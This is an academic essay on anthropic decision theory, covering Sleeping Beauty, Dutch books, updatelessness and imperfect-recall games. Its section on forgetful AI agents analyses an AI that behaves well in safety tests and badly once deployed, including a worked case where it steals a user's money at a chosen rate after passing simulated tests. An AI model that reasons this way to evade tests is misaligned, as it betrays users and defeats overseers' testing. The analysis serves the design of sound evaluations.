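A halfer gives each of the three possible trips, which end at the first exit, at home or at the motel, the probability it had in the bar. He then splits that probability equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. Reaching an exit doesn't make the longer trips any more likely, so under EDT he still maximises 4*p* − 3*p*² and chooses 2/3. He also values the best plan at 4/3 both in the bar and at an exit, which avoids an oddity that Grove and Halpern noticed and Piccione and Rubinstein describe. A thirder values the plan at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 when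 he reaches an exit, though he was certain to reach one. He would now turn down an offer of 4/3 that he had thought fair.

A halfer who follows CDT overestimates his chance of being at the first exit and continues too often, which is the opposite of the evidential thirder's mistake.

| Driver | Chance of continuing | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder with CDT | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Halfer with EDT | 0.67 | 1.33 |
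| Halfer with CDT | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Thirder with EDT | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, explains the pattern for bets that Beauty can take at every waking. Suppose a possible world has probability *P* and contains *N* wakings, and the bet pays *X* at each. Judged from Sunday, that world contributes *P* × *N* × *X* to the value of always betting. A thirder multiplies the probability by *N*, and an evidentialist multiplies the payoff by *N*. Either multiplication alone gives the right total. A halfer who uses CDT does neither. A thirder who uses EDT does both, which is why Kollin's first calculation gives −$50.

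In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the same matching for decisions under imperfect recall more generally. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) builds on that work. The ex ante optimal policy is always an equilibrium for a thirder with CDT and for a halfer with EDT, so neither has a reason to depart from it at any decision point. But worse policies can also be equilibria for these agents.

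One of Piccione and Rubinstein's other examples shows how an agent can get stuck with an inferior plan. A plan consists of two probabilities, *a* and *b*, one for each kind of decision point, and its value is *a*²*b* + 3*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The best plan sets both to 1 and is worth 1. The plan with *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 0 is worth only 3/4, but changing either probability alone makes it worse. An agent who reconsiders one kind of decision at a time will therefore stay with it. To improve on it, she would have to change both probabilities together, as she could have done when planning in advance.

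### Bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers. Beauty bets $15 on Tails on Sunday and $10 on Heads at each waking, all at even odds. If the coin lands Heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands Tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 overall either way.

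Briggs shows that this works against a halfer only if she follows CDT. A halfer who follows EDT expects to make the waking bet twice after Tails, so she values it at ½ × $10 − ½ × $20, or −$5, and declines. Briggs then constructs a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on Heads at even odds. At each waking, she can take a bet that loses $20 on Heads and wins $5 on Tails. She counts the Tails winnings twice and values the bet at ⅓ × −$20 + ⅔ × $10, or zero, so a tiny bonus makes her accept. She too loses $5 however the coin lands.

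The bookie must not profit from knowing what day it is. He could beat a thirder by offering a suitable bet on Monday only, but if she knew his plan, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday and refuse. In Hitchcock's version, the bookie sleeps, wakes and forgets along with Beauty, so she learns nothing from his offers.

Briggs proves that, given some assumptions about the bets, thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are not vulnerable to Dutch books. The proof covers halfers who keep their credence in Heads at 1/2 when they learn that it is Monday, but not followers of Lewis, who raise it to 2/3 and can then lose to a different set of bets.

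A Dutch book tests a credence and a decision theory together, so someone who loses can blame either. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the halfer position, accepts that Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss for a halfer who uses CDT, but argues that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

Briggs favours the thirder with CDT because evidence that has no bearing on the coin can change the halfer's credence in Heads. Suppose Beauty sees a piece of paper when she wakes, and a second coin decides whether it is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday or the other way round. If she sees red, she can rule out only the case where the first coin landed Heads and Monday's paper was blue. That leaves one Heads case and two Tails cases, all equally likely, so Briggs's halfer lowers her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/3. A halfer can avoid this by treating her present waking as randomly selected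 from her wakings in each world, which keeps her credence at 1/2.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, uses a similar set-up against evidentialists, whether they are halfers or thirders. Beauty wakes on both days. One coin determines whether her room is white or black on Monday, and a second determines whether it is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour on Tuesday. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket that returns 42 if the second coin lands Grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that returns 33 if the second coin landed Opposite. If she buys every ticket, she loses 2 however the coins land.

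In a white room, both halfers and thirders should give Opposite a credence of ⅔. Under CDT, the ticket is worth 22, so Beauty refuses to pay 24. Under EDT, she treats buying it as strong evidence that she would also buy one in a black room, because the two situations are symmetrical. If the coin landed Opposite, she will make 9 twice, and if it landed Grey, she will lose 24. Her expected gain is ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she buys.

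Briggs's proof doesn't apply here, because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. In the white room she has ruled out the possibility that Monday's room was black and Tuesday's is grey. That is the only case where buying in a black room loses money, so she judges the policy only by cases where it doesn't lose money.

Conitzer finds it implausible for an evidentialist to deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. If you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you should also expect her to be kind to people on her right. He adds that Beauty might even know from a brain scan that the colour of a room does not affect how she decides. His argument does not depend on memory loss, since it also works for two Beauties in separate rooms who share a bank account.

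The problem comes from combining EDT with updating. Always buying the second kind of ticket loses 3 on average as judged before the experiment, so an evidentialist who ranks whole policies then would decline. Anthony DiGiovanni nevertheless defends EDT with anthropic updating. A defender can say that Beauty has reason to care about what her choice is evidence for now, and no special reason to follow her earlier self's ranking of policies. Conitzer regards the sure loss as a sign of irrationality, since Beauty incurs it even when she knows the bookie's whole strategy.

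### When the predictor might be simulating you

CDT can also lead an agent to the ex ante optimal policy in Newcomb's problem if she changes her beliefs about where she is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the idea that the predictor may work by simulating her. If she gives a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation, taking one box has a 50 per cent chance of causing the million to be there, and its expected payoff is $499,500 higher than that of taking both.

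They don't discuss Sleeping Counterfact, but the same idea applies. Suppose that after Heads the predictor simulates both of the wakings at which the researchers would have asked for money. Beauty can then no longer infer from being asked that the coin landed Tails, because she could be in either simulation. There are two such wakings after Heads and two after Tails, so a thirder gives each outcome 1/2. If she expects to pay at the other waking, paying now is worth ½ × $250 − ½ × $100, or $75, even under CDT. But if she expects to refuse at the other waking, paying now can't secure the prize, so she refuses, which means that CDT permits the better policy of paying but doesn't require it.

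Simulations can also represent looser connections between agents. In one example, a woman's twin reasons much as she does but is less decisive. If the woman cooperates with probability *p*, the twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Cooper and colleagues show that this is the same as running three simulations of the woman and following the majority five times out of six. The twin acts twice, which makes six simulations, so the woman gives herself only a 1/7 chance of being the real one.

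The method fails in some problems where the other agent's behaviour jumps when *p* passes some value, because no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT compatible with the ex ante optimum there. It is also demanding, since the agent may have to believe that she is a simulation because someone resembles her.

Kollin has questioned whether doing better from an earlier point of view is always an advantage. In Procreation, a case from Schwarz's review of functional decision theory (FDT), a man must decide whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. An agent who follows FDT considers what would happen if his decision procedure gave a certain answer wherever it is used. If that procedure had led his father not to have children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he values existing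 even if he is miserable, so under FDT he has children. If he follows CDT instead, he treats his father's choice as settled and stays childless and happy.

Kollin points out that an agent who is deciding already exists. FDT "beats" CDT in this case only if the agent cares how many branches (ways things could have gone) he exists in. This is a stronger requirement than Beauty faces in declining the thirder's update, because he has to give weight to possibilities in which he was never born, whereas she wakes however the coin lands.

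## What the cases imply for updateless agents and for AI

In Sleeping Counterfact, Beauty does best on average if she declines both updates. Whether that gives her a reason to decline them falls under the first of three questions that Kollin, writing as SMK, separated in a March 2024 LessWrong thread with Wei Dai. He distinguished whether updatelessness is rationally compelling, whether we should build updateless AIs, and whether some agents, such as advanced AIs, will commit to being updateless. He thought that people on LessWrong often muddle them and that the answers will probably differ.

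Kollin does not apply the questions to Beauty, but her case shows how the answers could differ. Forgetting leaves her unsure what day it is, but once the researchers ask her for money, she knows how the coin landed. She can reasonably ask why she should pay for a prize she knows she won't get. But an engineer who builds a thousand Beauties and keeps their winnings should build ones that pay, because payers earn $25 each on average and refusers earn nothing. This is true even if refusing is rational for a Beauty who has been asked.

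If Beauty follows CDT, she would want to turn herself into a payer only before the prediction. A forgetful agent also can't rely on remembering a promise, so an AI whose memory may be reset would have to put the commitment somewhere the reset doesn't reach, such as its code.

Kollin told Dai that he had not seen a good argument that paying in counterfactual mugging is rational. Dai was unsure what people should do and regarded the problem as an interesting puzzle, but he was more confident that we should build AIs that pay. Dai asked whether Kollin doubted that too, and Kollin said he had no answer.

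Elsewhere on LessWrong, Dai suggests why people and AIs might differ. People seem to have indexical values: they care specifically about what happens to themselves, here and now. UDT leaves such values out because it ranks whole ways the world could go, so someone who cares about the person being asked for $100 may find its advice bizarre. Dai isn't sure that indexical values are justified even for people, and thinks they are probably irrelevant or undesirable in AIs.

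### Older versions of the idea

Dai began the thread by wondering why academic philosophers had neither taken up his ideas nor rediscovered them. Kollin answered that nobody had published a paper on UDT or stated it rigorously enough, and that philosophers already had similar ideas. One is Christopher Meacham's 2010 cohesive decision theory, in which an agent works out what credences she started with, finds the plan with the highest expected utility according to them, and carries out her part of it. Kollin regards its evidential version as essentially updateless EDT and its causal version as updateless CDT.

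He thinks resolute choice, which Edward McClennen set out in 1990, is more permissive. A resolute agent must rank plans as she would if she could settle everything with a single choice at the start, and must not change her favourite plan along the way. But she need not maximise expected utility. An agent who hates any risk of loss could resolve to refuse the counterfactual mugger and stick to that plan, whereas under UDT she must pay if she values money in proportion to its amount.

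Dai agreed that cohesive decision theory seems equivalent to updateless EDT or CDT, but said that UDT also treats the agent as an algorithm, so that one choice settles what the algorithm does wherever it runs. He knew of no academic work that had combined this idea with updatelessness before the papers on functional decision theory. When Kollin asked what was special about the combination, Dai said that it had seemed to solve many of the problems he cared about at once, but that he and others then kept finding new problems. He now sees UDT as a promising direction for research rather than a good decision theory.

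Kollin pointed out that an agent who follows sophisticated choice refuses to pay and is still dynamically consistent. Dai replied that she lacks what he called "self-endorsement", because if she could rewrite her decision theory before the toss, she would make herself pay. Kollin noted that philosophers have studied a similar property, self-recommendation, which a decision theory has if an agent using it to choose a decision theory would choose that same one.

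On Sunday, a sophisticated Beauty in Sleeping Counterfact expects to refuse to pay at every waking and win nothing. Her actions match her plan, but before the prediction she would spend up to $25 on a pill that made her pay. Dai's criticism is fair, although it doesn't show that she is wrong to refuse if she hasn't taken the pill. She can agree that being a payer is profitable but deny that this gives her a reason to pay now.

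### AI agents that forget

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that imperfect recall also arises in AI, even though computers can keep perfect records. Designers sometimes make AI agents forget in order to protect private data. Poker programs forget unimportant details of earlier play to model the present in more detail, a technique that was important in the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em. A system spread over many machines may have to act in one place before it learns what it has done in another. Someone can also run several copies of an agent in the same environment, where one copy doesn't know what another has just learned. Tewolde and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that it is also easier to specify what an AI will forget than what a person will.

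Safety testing can create absentmindedness. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, observe that an AI could behave well in tests and badly in the real world if it could tell them apart, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. For a test to work, the agent must not know whether it is in a simulation and must forget whether it has been in one before. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that people with access to an AI's source code can simulate its usual environment closely enough that the AI can't be sure whether it is in the simulation or the real environment.

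An example in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) has the same structure as the absentminded driver. An AI handles a user's money and can invest it, which is worth 1 to the AI, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user first runs the AI once in a simulation that it can't distinguish from reality. If it steals there, it never gets the money and receives 0. If it steals with probability *p* whenever it has to choose, its expected payoff is

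(1 − *p*)² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* − 2*p*².

The AI's best policy is to steal a quarter of the time, which gives an expected payoff of 9/8. It then passes the test and steals the real money in about 19 per cent of cases. With a second simulation, the expected payoff would be (1 − *p*)²(1 + 2*p*), which is highest when *p* is 0, so an AI that followed its ex ante optimal policy would never steal.

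That calculation, which is not in the paper, depends on how the AI reasons about where it is. A thirder who follows EDT counts later decision points twice, as in the driver's case, and so favours policies that end the run early. It would steal about 42 per cent of the time with one simulation and still about 20 per cent with two. The designer of such a test therefore needs to know how the AI forms self-locating beliefs as well as the AI's goals.

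Even an AI that aims at the ex ante optimal policy may not find it, so in practice an updateless AI will have to approximate it. Finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. A leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems in the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues. Faster methods find policies that a thirder who uses CDT has no reason to deviate from, but these can be worse than the optimal policy.

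### Copies that are not quite identical

Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that approximation causes trouble for one version of UDT. Suppose you and a twin can each give up one point so that the other gets two points. You each gain 1 if you both cooperate and 0 if you both defect. If only one of you cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 2.

UDT's followers usually reason that the twins run the same algorithm, so both will do whatever it outputs, and it should output "cooperate". This reasoning uses a logical counterfactual, in which the agent asks what would follow if the algorithm had a certain output. But real agents have different amounts of computing power and take different shortcuts. Kollin says they are then running different algorithms, even if both are trying to follow the same ideal theory. Changing your algorithm's output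 does not change the output of your twin's, so you do better by defecting whatever your twin does.

Kollin therefore prefers a version that uses conditional probabilities, such as the probability that your twin cooperates given that you do. He gives no figures, but suppose two imperfect twins make the same choice 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice it is. Given that you cooperate, you can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. Given that you defect, you can expect 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points. So you cooperate, although neither twin's choice affects the other's.

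A defender of logical counterfactuals can say that the twins might happen to run exactly the same algorithm. With these payoffs, the chance of that would have to be above 1/2 to justify cooperating, and Kollin thinks it is tiny because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. Both players might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple cases like this one, but he answers that they would have to agree precisely on which cases are simple. One reader replied that Kollin takes the rules about logical structure too seriously, since an agent's model of that structure is only a practical tool. If so, an agent may be free to model near-copies as one algorithm, though it would then need some rule for how similar they must be.

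Kollin denies that there is any neutral measure of which decision theory performs best, and he assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent. He also warns that two agents may approximate the theory too poorly to notice how similar they are.

His argument also matters for an agent that doesn't know which copy or awakening it is. If every awakening runs exactly the same algorithm, the two versions of UDT agree. But suppose the drug makes Beauty reason a little differently on Tuesday, and the predictor in Sleeping Counterfact predicts each awakening separately. If she uses logical counterfactuals, she treats her choice at the other awakening as fixed. Like a CDT follower who thinks she may be in a simulation, she then pays only if she expects to pay at the other awakening too, so she may end up refusing at both. If she uses conditional probabilities,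 paying is strong evidence that she also pays at the other awakening, so she values paying at close to $25 and pays.

Cooperation can also fail because the players' situations differ. One remedy is to be updateless about which player you are, and choose a policy for both sides as if you might be on either. This resembles the thought experiments of John Rawls and John Harsanyi, in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it. Kollin accepts that this can restore cooperation between ideal agents, but doubts that it works when one player has more computing power. The stronger player must think it likely enough that it is the weaker one in some nearby branch, and may also have to leave some of its computing power unused. He adds that this kind of updatelessness may partly be a matter of what the agent cares about. Beauty can more easily ignore which day it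 is, because both wakings are hers and affect the same bank account.

### Possibilities nobody had thought of

An updateless agent relies on its prior, which may leave out important possibilities. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Kollin worry that early AIs might rush into commitments to gain an advantage over rivals, before they have thought of all the relevant possibilities. When a closed-minded agent discovers a new possibility, it keeps to its plan, whereas an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of that possibility. It then switches to whichever plan still available is best by that prior.

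Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor, which moves first after foreseeing how she will respond. If she would dare whatever happens, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve on seeing it dare, it dares and she gets −1. She therefore commits to daring. Then she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever she does. If she dares against one of these, they crash and she gets −10.

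Suppose she decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 1/2 at the start. With that prior, daring has an expected value of −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. She would do the same for any probability above 1/10. She does not count the predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy, because that would be updating.

But a normal predictor can exploit this. It dares so that she will think of crazy predictors, and she gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. She can prevent this only by continuing to dare, which has an expected value of −5 under her revised prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin conclude that an agent cannot always be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable, and they prefer ex ante optimality.

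Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the LessWrong post on commitment races that they quote, objected in the comments that the race starts again, because agents could do "crazy" things to make others revise their priors and give in. The authors replied that someone who had known about crazy opponents from the beginning would also have wanted to swerve, so Alice is no worse off than if she had been fully aware. This is a good defence of open-mindedness, but it doesn't stop agents from racing to commit first.

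Kollin connected the proposal to Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which can use "ur-priors". He interprets these as the credences an agent should have had if she had been more aware, and they change as she discovers new possibilities. The post considers only agents whose awareness grows. But if someone resets an AI's memory, the AI could also lose a possibility it had discovered, so it might swerve before the reset and dare after it.

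### What training may teach

Whether advanced AIs will be updateless depends partly on how companies train them. In a 2026 experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on 32 dilemmas against another instance of itself. Most had the payoffs described above, and none used terms such as "prisoner" or "decision theory". For each dilemma, they sampled 16 answers at a time and scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the probability of answers that scored above the group's average.

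This method rewards defection. If 90 per cent of the answers in a large group cooperate, a cooperating answer scores 0.8 and a defecting one scores 1.8. Defection therefore becomes more common, although the answers would score higher if they all cooperated.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, in 1,000 samples. The researchers also gave it 130 questions from DTBench, a test of models' views on decision theory. On 24 questions its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it changed the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so the training had affected its views on other problems too. Two models without this training, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

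The experiment tests twin dilemmas, not self-location. Kimi never had to work out which awakening it was in or whether it had already made the same choice, so the results don't show whether it would reason like a halfer or a thirder, or pay in Sleeping Counterfact. The researchers also chose an artificial set-up to make the effect easy to produce, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training.

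Defecting isn't always a sign of CDT either. Two instances of a model have the same probability of cooperating, but they can still give different answers by chance. If Kimi considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, its estimate that the other instance cooperates rises only to 2/3 if it cooperates itself, and falls only to 1/3 if it defects. Cooperating is then worth 1/3 of a point and defecting 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting too. This also limits Kollin's argument for conditional probabilities, since even twins with identical code may not behave similarly enough.

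Readers disagreed about what the result implies for commercial models. Some expected companies to reward teams of agents for their joint score, which would favour cooperation and perhaps theories other than CDT. Another expected commercial pressure to produce "son-of-CDT", the agent that a follower of CDT would choose to build or become. Such an agent could keep commitments that are useful from now on without accepting the rest of UDT. In Sleeping Counterfact, it would pay if it had committed to paying before the predictor examined it, and refuse otherwise.
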